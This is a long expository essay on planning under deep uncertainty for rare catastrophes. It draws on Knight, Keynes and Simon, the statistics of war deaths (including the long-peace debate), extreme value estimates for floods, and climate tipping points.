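# Deep uncertainty about rare catastrophes and the limits of bounded rationality in planning across generations

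## Risk, deep uncertainty and bounded rationality in planning for later generations

Planning for later generations means making choices that people will live with long after those who made them have died. Nuclear waste stores, arms treaties, city water supplies and sea walls all require it. Suppose a coastal town has to decide how high to build a sea wall that should stand for a hundred years. The wall will outlast everyone who votes on it, and many of the people who will depend on it are not yet born. A higher wall costs more today but reduces the chance that a storm will come over the top.

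Engineers usually describe such storms by their return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so two can come in the same decade. A rare catastrophe is an event with a small chance in any year and losses large enough to change the prospects of a whole society. A flood big enough to destroy the town would be a rare catastrophe on the town's scale. Great wars, environmental disasters and large attacks can be rare catastrophes for countries or the world, and people who plan for them face the same difficulties as the town, usually in a worse form.

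### From one year to a century

Let p be the chance that a flood comes over the wall in any one year. The chance that the year passes without one is 1 − p. If the years are independent of each other and p never changes, the chance of T dry years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that the event happens at least once over the T years, is whatever remains:

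1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 1 percent, the cumulative risk is about 4 percent over a four-year council term, 26 percent over thirty years and 63 percent over a century. A councillor who ignores the 100-year flood will probably not see one during a single term, but the town will probably see one during the life of the wall. If the town builds against the 1,000-year flood instead, p falls to 0.1 percent and the risk over a century to 9.5 percent. To bring the century's risk down to 1 percent, it would have to build against roughly the 10,000-year flood, and no tide gauge has run for anywhere near that long.

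The formula holds only if floods are independent and occur at a constant rate. They are not independent if storms come in clusters, as wars perhaps do too. For the same average rate, clustering makes both a century with no flood and a century with several floods more likely than the formula gives. The rate is not constant for a town beside a rising sea, so flooding there is not what statisticians call a stationary process, in which the underlying rates and the distribution of sizes do not change over time.

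Even where both conditions hold, the town may not know p. Suppose the engineers think the yearly chance is either 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent and have no reason to favour one over the other. The risk over a century is 9.5 percent at the low rate and 85 percent at the high rate, so the average risk is about 47 percent. Putting the average yearly chance of 1 percent into the formula instead gives 63 percent, which is too high. Even the correct average describes neither possibility well, because the town is either fairly safe or in serious trouble. Reporting only the average hides the fact that the engineers cannot tell which.

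### Where the odds come from

Much therefore depends on how people arrive at p. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by their origin. He was trying to explain why firms make profits when competition ought to remove them, and he concluded that firms face some uncertainty that no one can measure. Reasoning alone gives the odds for a fair die, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw one a few hundred thousand times to find out. The probability of a fire in a building has to come from counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method. The decision is too unlike others for a count to mean much, so the manufacturer forms an estimate and then, separately, an opinion of how far to trust it.

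Knight used "risk" for odds that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for the rest. The difference matters in practice because risks can be pooled. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a steady share of them does, so the loss becomes a cost of business like wages. Fire insurance pools losses in the same way for owners who have only one building each. Pooling is impossible when there are no similar decisions to group together.

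Planning a sea wall falls somewhere between two of Knight's examples: insuring a building against fire, where many similar cases give a probability, and deciding whether to expand a factory, where there are too few similar cases to do so. Ordinary high tides are frequent enough for an engineer to count. Storms large enough to destroy the town may appear in the record once or not at all, so anyone looking for more cases has to use records from other coasts and other centuries. Knight wrote that real cases run through all gradations, and that nothing is so unique that a person cannot find similar cases by relaxing the standard of similarity. For a great flood or a great war, then, the argument is mostly over how far one can relax that standard before the count stops being informative.

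Knight also seems to undercut his own distinction when he says that, in a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the odds are measurable. He gives the example of an urn with three red balls to every black one. A person who knows the mixture bets on those odds, and a person who knows only that the urn holds both colours has to bet as if the chances were even, so both end up with a number. Knight thought intelligent people rarely treat a case as wholly isolated unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake, which is roughly the town's position. One could conclude that the distinction does not matter here, since the council must pick some height, and any height implies some view of the odds.

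That seems half right. The council does have to choose, but Knight also held that people act on their confidence in an opinion as much as on the opinion itself. A council that distrusts its figure has options it would not arrive at from the figure alone, such as paying for foundations that could carry a taller wall later.

The best-known examples of odds that nobody can calculate come from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of the previous year. They are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered life expectancy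 only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so. Many people in 1937 feared a war, which began two and a half years later, and Keynes did not deny that they had grounds for fear. He argued that there was no method for calculating its probability.

Keynes thought that people who must act anyway behave as if they had done the calculation. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. They assume that existing prices and opinions correctly sum up what is to come. Because they know their own judgement is worthless, they copy everyone else. The council could easily do all of this. It would assume that the sea will behave as it has within living memory, take the high price of seafront houses as a sign that the seafront is safe, and build to the height that the next town chose. Keynes complained that beliefs with so little foundation hold steady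 for years and then collapse all at once. The council's beliefs could collapse after a single night of flooding on a neighbouring coast.

The word "whatever" makes this a strong claim, but it can be partly tested. People can write down probabilities for wars and prices, wait, and count how often they were right, provided the period is short enough for someone to check. People who make forecasts a century ahead will not live to learn from the results.

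The town faces what is now called deep uncertainty, a state in which planners do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model that produces them. This definition closely follows the one in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. It is broader than Knight's in two ways. First, it covers uncertainty about the model as well as the probabilities. Two competent engineers may disagree about how fast the ice sheets will melt, and no record of past floods can settle the question. Second, it covers disagreement. Even if each engineer has a definite probability, the council is still in deep uncertainty if the two probabilities differ and it has no good way to choose between them.

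Planners had asked what the long-term future will bring. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) instead asked which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests. This helps, but it does not eliminate probabilities altogether, because someone still has to decide which futures are worth including in the comparison.

### Planners with limited minds

Even if the odds were available, the council's planners would have trouble using them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out what the economists' ideal decision-maker has to do. This person must know exactly what each possible outcome would be, so that no consequence is unanticipated, and rank every outcome against every other. To maximise the expected result, they must also attach a definite probability to each outcome of each option. Simon saw a "complete lack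 of evidence" that people perform these computations, or can, in any choice of real complexity.

Simon proposed to study choice by agents with the information and computing capacity that people actually have. Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited information, attention and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the phrase in 1957; in his 1955 paper he wrote of "limited" rationality.

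Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game of chess, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He cut the number of lines worth examining to below a hundred by looking only for a clearly winning position and then checking the opponent's replies. Similarly, someone selling a house can decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Under the best possible rule, the seller would set each day's price equal to what they could expect to get by waiting, which requires knowing the likely offers on every later day. Simon's ordinary seller instead starts high, watches the offers and adjusts.

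By 1956 Simon was using the word "satisfice" for this. To satisfice is to go through the options and stop at the first one that meets an aspiration level, a threshold for what counts as good enough. In the formal version, the chooser marks every outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, without using probabilities. Applied to the wall, the rule would reject any design with a failure on the chooser's list of outcomes, but it offers no protection against failures missing from that list. Simon noted that, for the purposes of his model, he would not distinguish between the outcomes that can happen and the ones the chooser perceives. That is harmless for a house sale, but with rare catastrophes the difference between the two is much of the problem.

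Aspiration levels also rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. This keeps the house seller from going far wrong, since a price set too high brings no buyers and the seller soon notices. The town gets no such correction, because a wall that is too low for the 100-year flood has about a 74 percent chance of standing for thirty years without that flood arriving. Throughout that time the wall will look satisfactory, and a council short of money may even conclude that it overspent.

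Some economists argue that a boundedly rational person who stops searching early is still maximising, subject to constraints, once we count the time, money and effort that searching and thinking take. Simon's 1955 answer was that the chooser generally does not know how much they will take, so cannot weigh it. His answer looks especially strong for rare catastrophes. Whether another year of flood research is worth paying for depends on how likely and how bad the flood is, which is what the research is supposed to find out.

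Simon gave students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an uncertain event whose odds they could not compute. They disliked the option that promised either large profit or ruin, and many tried to invent new options that were less sensitive to the event. He called this crude empiricism and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence. It is still suggestive, because they were looking for something like what planners now call a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures though it may be the best in none.

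Simon's remarks on time bear even more directly on later generations. He suggested that a chooser who cannot plan indefinitely can pick a planning horizon and put a value on the position that remains when the horizon arrives. Getting that value exactly right would require planning beyond the horizon, but discounting, which gives future benefits less weight the further off they are, makes errors in the value matter less. This lets the council plan carefully for the thirty years of the construction loan and enter everything afterwards as one rough figure, which discounting then shrinks. Everything that happens to the town's residents after year thirty is counted only in that figure.

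A long-run plan, for the town or for a government, therefore takes three steps. Planners have to estimate the odds of the events that could wreck it. They can fail because the record is too short to contain the worst events, particularly where sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Planners also have to make contingency plans, which are decisions made in advance about what to do if a particular event occurs. They can fail here because nobody gives attention to something that almost certainly will not happen this year, or because nobody has thought of it. Finally, they have to judge how well off later people will be, since a council that expects later generations to be rich will leave them more of the costs. That judgement can fail because it assumes steady growth, which a single catastrophe could end.

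## Why the record of past wars cannot fix the odds of the largest ones

Historians have counted wars about as thoroughly as anyone has counted any kind of great catastrophe, so war is a good test of how much planners can learn from past counts. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, pioneered the statistical study of war. He collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, and proposed a model of them that researchers still use as a starting point.

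In Richardson's model, wars start at random at a constant rate, so the chance of a new war this year is the same however long the world has been at peace. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the cumulative risk formula for floods rests on much the same assumption. War sizes follow a power law, meaning the chance of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α for some fixed α. Neither the rate nor α changes over time, so the process is stationary.

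### What an exponent of 1.53 means

The American computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) tested the model on more complete data than Richardson had in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. His source was the widely used Correlates of War list, which contains 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16,634,907 battle deaths. Clauset could not distinguish the timing of these wars from a Poisson process, or their sizes from a power law, although the power law holds only for the 51 wars with 7,061 or more battle deaths. For those wars, he estimates α at 1.53 ± 0.07.

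That exponent describes wars of one particular size. A planner usually wants the chance that a war reaches at least a given size, and for that the exponent drops by one:

P(size ≥ x) ∝ x^−0.53

Ten to the power −0.53 is about 0.3, so for every hundred wars that reach a given size, about thirty reach ten times that size and about nine reach a hundred times. Most familiar quantities don't follow this pattern. Clauset imagines a United States in which heights follow a power law but still average about 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

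With an exponent this low, the theoretical average is infinite. If wars are sorted into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below, each band holds about 0.3 times as many wars as the one before. Those wars are ten times as deadly, so each band adds about three times as many deaths as the one before, and the total keeps growing. No real war can kill an infinite number of people, but within the range of sizes seen so far, the average death toll still depends mostly on the largest war in the record and tends to rise as the record gets longer. Under this power law, doubling the number of wars typically multiplies the average by about 1.8. An average taken over a few quiet decades will nearly always be too low.

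### Ninety-five wars and one quiet spell

Large wars seem to have become less frequent since the Second World War. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of the 19 began between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. Historians and political scientists call the postwar period the long peace.

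Clauset tested whether luck could produce long periods of peace or violence by simulating histories in which the odds of large wars never changed. He kept the real starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the list of real sizes, so the same size could be drawn more than once. One simulated history might include two wars the size of the Second World War, and more than a third had no war that large. Of the simulated histories, 62 percent had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11 percent had a period as violent as 1914–1939.

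The 62 percent figure is the chance of a long peace somewhere in the 181 years, not of one beginning in 1940. Suppose instead that someone had picked the period from 1940 onwards before seeing the data. If the 24 large wars fell at random across the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer landing in the last 64 would be about 10 percent. That makes luck a much less convincing explanation. But researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they reject luck, and nobody picked 1940 in advance. It is an attractive starting date partly because the deadliest war on the list had just begun.

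Clauset also ran the simulation forward to see how long the present pattern would have to last before it became convincing evidence of a change. If large wars continued at one every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before 95 percent of the simulated histories had produced more large wars than that. Even with no large wars after 2003, reaching that point would take only a few decades less. He concluded that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic, but he did not rule one out.

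If the process that generates wars is constant, Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. A simpler calculation, which extends the power law upwards from the 51 wars above the threshold, gives about 37 percent when the exponent α is 1.53. Changing α by Clauset's margin of error, 0.07, gives 55 percent at 1.46 and 23 percent at 1.60. For a war ten times as deadly as the Second World War, the same two exponents give 24 percent and 6 percent. The further the estimate goes beyond the recorded wars, the more a small error in α affects it, and the record contains no war of that size that could correct it.

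A constant rate of conflict for the world also does not imply a constant rate for any two countries. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps between successive armed conflicts involving the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and displays of force as well as wars. Gaps between about 250 days and about 55 years followed a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. If conflicts between the same two states tend to recur either soon or only after a long time, a government cannot assume that the world's average rate applies to it.

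### Two thousand years and a limit on deaths

One response to a short record is to find a longer one. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The data include civilian deaths, civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb also found a tail so heavy that the average death toll appeared to be infinite. They estimated that conflicts at least ten times as deadly are about a fifth as frequent, slightly rarer than Clauset estimated.

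The average cannot really be infinite, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb took the world's 2015 population of 7.2 billion as the upper limit, H. They then transformed each death toll y with a formula in which L is the smallest size considered:

φ(y) = L − H log((H − y)/(H − L))

The formula barely changes the death toll of any war yet fought. Cirillo and Taleb's figure of 73 million deaths for the Second World War becomes about 73.4 million. The change grows enormously as the toll approaches the whole human population. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion deaths to about 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would go to infinity. Because the transformed numbers have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could use standard extreme value theory to fit their tail and then convert the result back into real deaths. This gives what they call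 the shadow mean, the finite average implied by the fitted tail, including wars larger than any in the record.

When past death tolls are scaled up to the 2015 population, conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths killed an average of 17.7 million people. The shadow mean, which is estimated from a fitted tail capped at the world population, is 36.9 million. Raising the cap to 9 billion people moves it only to about 40 million. A planner who used the historical average would therefore be assuming less than half of the expected loss. That comparison depends on the tail keeping its shape all the way up to the cap. Nobody can check its shape beyond 19 percent of humanity, the largest share that any conflict in the data killed, in China's Three Kingdoms period.

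Death tolls for ancient wars are unreliable. The usual estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million dead, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times smaller. They repeated their analysis 100,000 times, each time removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, and in more than 99 percent of the runs the tail stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite average. Varying the death tolls between the lowest and highest published estimates also had little effect. These checks support the finding of a heavy tail, but they are weaker evidence about the timing of the largest wars, because there have been very few.

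| Conflicts with more than | Average wait, actual deaths | Average wait, deaths scaled to 2015 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 34 years | 13 years |
| 5 million deaths | 93 years | 35 years |
| 10 million deaths | 133 years | 52 years |
| 50 million deaths | 346 years | 104 years |

Cirillo and Taleb argue from these waits that sixty years without a conflict killing more than 5 million people is far too short to show that such conflicts have become less likely. If they occur once every 93 years on average, a 60-year gap has about a 52 percent chance of occurring by luck. With scaled deaths and an average wait of 35 years, the chance is about 18 percent, which is still not small. The longest waits are themselves uncertain, since fewer than six gaps of 346 years fit into two thousand years. In their abstract, Cirillo and Taleb describe the results as at odds with the long peace,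 but in the body of the paper they write that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change. Their waiting times support only the second statement.

### The case that war has declined

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a much broader case for declining violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker recognized the heavy tail. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes him as calling a war with 100 million dead "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely". He can accept that risk and still think the underlying odds have fallen.

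Much of the evidence for a decline in war comes from dividing deaths by population. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, revised the battle deaths for 1900 to 2002 and found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again later. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found little evidence of a decline in the unadjusted numbers but found one after adjusting for population. The case for a decline therefore depends largely on the choice of measure.

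Spagat and colleagues defend dividing war deaths by world population by comparing it to homicide. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador, but its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high, and the rate is what matters to someone deciding where it is safe to live. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes everyone on earth contributes equally to a war's violence, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more deadly. He adds that population has grown so much in two centuries that almost any constant number of deaths will look like a decline. Both points seem right, because they concern different quantities. The per-person figure measures an individual's risk, but a long-range planner needs to know the chance of another war that kills tens of millions, and the raw numbers are the safer guide to that.

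Another line of evidence, change-point analysis, does not depend on adjusting for population. A change point is a date at which the pattern of the data shifts. To look for one, a statistician fits one distribution to the wars before a candidate date and another to those after it, then checks whether the pair describes the record better than a single distribution. Extra distributions always improve the fit somewhat, so the method has to penalise each one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, searched the same 95 wars and found 1950 to be the most likely change point. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, whereas Clauset concentrated on the largest. According to Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, wars after the change had a lower median death toll and a less heavy tail.

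They also describe considerable uncertainty about the date, with 1939 and 1965 as likely alternatives. In *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Cunen said that a change point in 1965 was not "bomb-proof", though it was the clearest one in the data. She also noted that Clauset had tested only 1945. A few years make a difference because moving the change point to 1950 puts the Korean War, with over half a million battle deaths, in the more violent period. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the earlier wars include both world wars, and a heavy tail makes such totals unreliable.

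Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of change points and chose no dates in advance. They first tested existing methods on artificial data drawn from power laws, and found that most of them reported changes that were not there. They chose a method that uses two different penalties, and fully trusted a date only when both identified it. Applied to real wars, including civil wars, the method found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones around the 1830s and in 1994. The dates around the two world wars appeared in both raw and per-person data, and Cirillo and Taleb's transformation usually made little difference. The method found no change in conflicts where no state took part, which suggests that it does not find changes everywhere.

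These results are good evidence that the pattern of wars has changed over the past two centuries, but less clear evidence of an unusual peace. If the unusual period was 1910 to 1950, the years since may have been a return to something closer to normal, and another period like 1910 to 1950 could begin.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller agreed with Clauset in *Only the Dead* (2019) after fitting separate power laws to wars before and after 1945 and finding no significant difference between their slopes. Spagat and colleagues think that flaws in the data led both men to the wrong conclusion. The Correlates of War list generally counts a war from the nineteenth or early twentieth century only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore leaves out the Opium Wars and includes no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. These omissions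 make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011.

In that list, about 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950 and about 0.8 a year in the 61 years afterwards, when 49 began. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. The same chance for wars above the median size of 4,178 killed is a little over 3 percent. For the largest quarter of wars, there is no good evidence of a slowdown. Spagat and colleagues attribute that to small numbers, and they are probably right that it shows little either way. They calculate that even for wars above the median size, a real 30 percent fall in the rate would go undetected more than half the time.

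By their counts, three of the wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed began before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four after 1950. That is ten in the first 151 years and four in the next 61, or about one every fifteen years in both periods. Fourteen wars are too few to prove that the rate stayed the same, but they give a planner no reason to assume that it fell. The clear decline is in small and medium wars.

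New wars can still change the result. By March 2023, Spagat and colleagues judged that the war in Ukraine was almost surely already in the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. They calculated that four wars of that size in the twenty years after 2011 would make the slowdown in such wars statistically insignificant. Five had occurred in the preceding twenty years, all before 1998. They still expect the next few decades to resemble 1951–2011 more than the century and a half before it.

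Clauset wrote his chapter before these change-point analyses came out, so it answers them only indirectly. He accepts substantial evidence that forces such as trade, alliances and democracy reduce war. But alliances can unravel and democracies can turn into autocracies, and he thinks some forces behind peace may provoke a reaction, as when closer economic ties feed nationalism. He also suggests that the global record may look steady because wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while Europe grew peaceful. If so, the constant rate is partly a coincidence and can't be relied on to continue.

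The dispute matters less to a planner than it might seem, because the record is too thin to pin down the odds of the very largest wars on either view. If Clauset is right, all 95 wars bear on the future, but too few of them were large. If Fagan and colleagues are right, the wars before 1950 followed a different pattern, so the relevant record is shorter and contains no world war.

### What a record without events shows

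No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the yearly chance p has been constant, the probability of 81 quiet years is (1 − p)^81. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the highest p that gives 81 quiet years at least a 5 percent chance, which is about 3.6 percent a year. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of quiet years gives 3.7 percent.

The record since 1945 sets only a very loose upper limit of 3.6 percent on the yearly chance of one of the largest wars. At that rate, the cumulative risk over a century is about 97 percent, but the record is also compatible with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent.

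As calculated for the sea wall, a century stays quiet about 90 percent of the time if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, and about 37 percent of the time if it is 1 percent. A quiet century therefore favours the lower figure by only 2.5 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up about 71 percent confident in the lower one, and would need about 330 quiet years for the odds to reach 20 to 1. A quiet century barely helps to distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent, since it favours the lower figure by about 1.1 to 1.

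With so little evidence, the planner's estimate depends mostly on the starting assumptions. One textbook approach starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 81 years without one of the largest wars, it gives about a 1.2 percent chance of one in the next year and a 55 percent chance over the next century. Another standard starting point, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100 percent, and its estimates are about 0.6 percent and 33 percent. The record cannot establish which starting point is better.

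A count of zero also leaves out what people know about how dangerous each year was. Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Rosemary Foot's finding that the Korean War came perilously close to going nuclear. The count treats 1951 and 1995 as the same evidence, though few historians would say the danger was equal in both years. If the yearly chance was several percent during the worst crises and close to zero in between, the average over 81 years is a poor guide to the risk in any particular future year, including during the next crisis.

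## Hazards that change and opponents who adapt

The danger of nuclear war can change within days. The odds of other catastrophes change more slowly, but they can still shift a lot over the life of a plan. A coastal town's 100-year flood may have become a 50-year flood by the time its wall is old. A government that guards against one kind of attack may lead attackers to switch to another. Physical hazards are easier to plan for because they do not adapt to get around defenses. But even if the odds of a flood never change, they are hard to estimate from a short record.

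### How a few decades of tides become a 100-year flood

No town can wait several centuries to count its 100-year floods. Engineers usually take the highest water level in each year of the tide-gauge record, remove the slow rise in sea level, and fit a curve called the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Under broad conditions, the maximum of a large number of independent values tends to follow this curve. According to *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency recommends the method for places with more than thirty years of observations. The fitted curve gives the chance that a year's highest level stays at or below z:

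F(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ is close to a typical year's maximum, σ measures the spread, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) explains, a positive ξ means a heavier tail and a negative ξ means that there is a highest possible level. The 100-year level is the z at which F(z) equals 0.99. For a return period of T years, the level is

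z = μ + (σ/ξ) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

or μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when ξ is zero.

Suppose the town's engineers somehow know that μ is 2 metres and σ is 20 centimetres, and are unsure only about ξ.

| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.74 m | 3.20 m |
| 0 | 2.92 m | 3.84 m |
| 0.1 | 3.17 m | 5.02 m |

An estimate of ξ from a thirty-year record commonly has an error of 0.1 or more, so the engineers could not confidently tell which of these three rows was right. The rows differ by about 40 centimetres for the 100-year flood, which the council could cover by building a little higher, but by 1.8 metres for the 10,000-year flood.

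Estimates from real gauges have similar problems. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) shows that estimates of even the 20-year flood need about 60 years of data to stabilize, and the 100-year flood should need more. On the Rhine, *Statistical regionalization for estimation of extreme river discharges* (2016) reports that fitting some stations separately gave implausibly large 500-year flows with very wide margins of error.

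The usual remedy is to borrow evidence from elsewhere. Pooling similar Rhine stations gave steadier estimates and narrower margins, mainly because it steadied ξ. For Sheerness in south-east England, *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) added a starting assumption about ξ drawn from estimates at many sites, which cut the width of the 95 percent interval for the 10,000-year level by 2.5 metres. The interval narrowed because the method assumes that the tail at Sheerness resembles the tails at other gauges, not because anyone had observed more extreme floods there. This assumption applies Knight's relaxed standard of similarity, and the narrower interval is only as reliable as the assumption.

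### Odds that rise under the wall

Now suppose the flood's yearly chance rises in equal steps from 1 percent to 2 percent over the century. Because the chance differs each year, the engineers multiply together each year's chance of staying dry, which gives about 0.22. The risk of at least one flood is therefore about 78 percent, compared with 63 percent if the yearly chance had stayed at 1 percent.

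Most of the extra risk comes in the second fifty years, when the councillors who chose the wall's height will be dead. The chance of a flood is 47 percent in the first fifty years and 59 percent in the second, compared with 39 percent in each period at a constant rate.

The town would also struggle to notice the change. Fifty dry years have a 61 percent chance if the rate is constant and a 53 percent chance if it is rising, so they are almost no evidence either way. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) illustrates the same problem with temperature. The true change in 100-year extremes was known from thousand-year climate simulations, but estimates from 20-year pieces had sampling errors about as large as the change.

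Changes in extremes are easier to see when records from many places are pooled. In a stable climate with independent years, each of n years is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest year sets a record is 1/n. A century of observations should therefore contain about five records, most of them early on. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) compares this expected rate with land observations from 2016 to 2024. All-time daily heat records were more than four times as frequent as expected, and records for the wettest day were more than 40 percent more frequent. Cold records occurred at about half the expected rate or less.

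The frequency of heat records depends on how fast the climate warms as well as how warm it is. Fischer and colleagues project that by the end of the century, heat records will be 15.7 times as frequent under a high-emissions scenario as in a stable climate, but only 1.8 times as frequent under a very low-emissions one, which is less frequent than today. A planner who assumes that the odds can only get worse would be wrong about some futures. They also warn against reading too much into the size of a record, because when a quantity has a heavy tail, as daily rainfall typically does, the margin by which new records beat old ones tends to grow even in a stable climate.

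The evidence becomes weaker as the events become rarer. In *Record-setting heavy precipitation occurrence in 2024*, Thackeray, Norris and colleagues (2026) counted days wetter than the local 99th percentile for 1980–2014, which should make up 1 percent of days. In 2024 they made up 1.2 percent worldwide, the highest share from 1979 to 2025. About 40 percent of that excess is associated with the rise in global temperature and about 20 percent with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For days beyond the 99.9th percentile, the 2024 excess was larger, at 44 percent above the expected share, but the long-term trend was less certain and depended more on the choice of baseline years. The wettest day in a century, which a town might need to plan for, is far rarer than either kind of day.

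The return period of an extreme event can depend on the underlying trend. Global sea surface temperature jumped by a record margin in 2023–2024, and *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* estimates that this was a 1-in-512-year event at the current rate of warming, with a 95 percent range from 205 to 1,185 years. Without human-caused warming, the jump would not have been possible. The 512-year figure therefore gives the odds in one year at the current rate, not how long people will wait for the next such jump.

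Forecasting an unprecedented event a few days ahead is a different task, but it suffers from the same shortage of examples. Some weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, describes a comparison in which such models mostly beat a leading physics-based model but lost to it on record-breaking events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that learned models that issue a range of possible outcomes beat physics-based models on record-breaking heat. It sets its thresholds in advance and does not select the days on which a record fell. This choice matters because scoring forecasters only on the days when disaster struck rewards whoever always predicts disaster,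 a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

### Thresholds that nobody has crossed before

A gradual rise in risk gives the town some time to respond. But parts of the climate may instead cross a tipping point, shifting from one stable state to another and failing to shift back when the original cause eases. A much-studied example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild.

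Hopes of predicting such a shift rest mainly on critical slowing down. A system losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and each measurement becomes more like the one before. From these signs, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* predicts a collapse between 2037 and 2109, with 95 percent confidence. That range holds only if the underlying model is approximately right.

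*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) gives reasons to doubt warnings based on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Greenhouse gases are changing quickly compared with the deep ocean, and a system under fast pressure can tip before its present state has lost stability. There may also be more than one state to tip into. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have four alternative stable states, including partial collapses in the north or the south, and slowing down does not show which one the ice sheet would tip into. Earthquake forecasters can test their methods on past earthquakes, but there is no past collapse under human-caused warming on which to test these warnings.

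*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) used 50,000 simulated series in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed, and found that the usual warning indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. There may still be a useful signal nearer the event, but the collapsing and surviving simulations were hard to tell apart until shortly before the tipping point.

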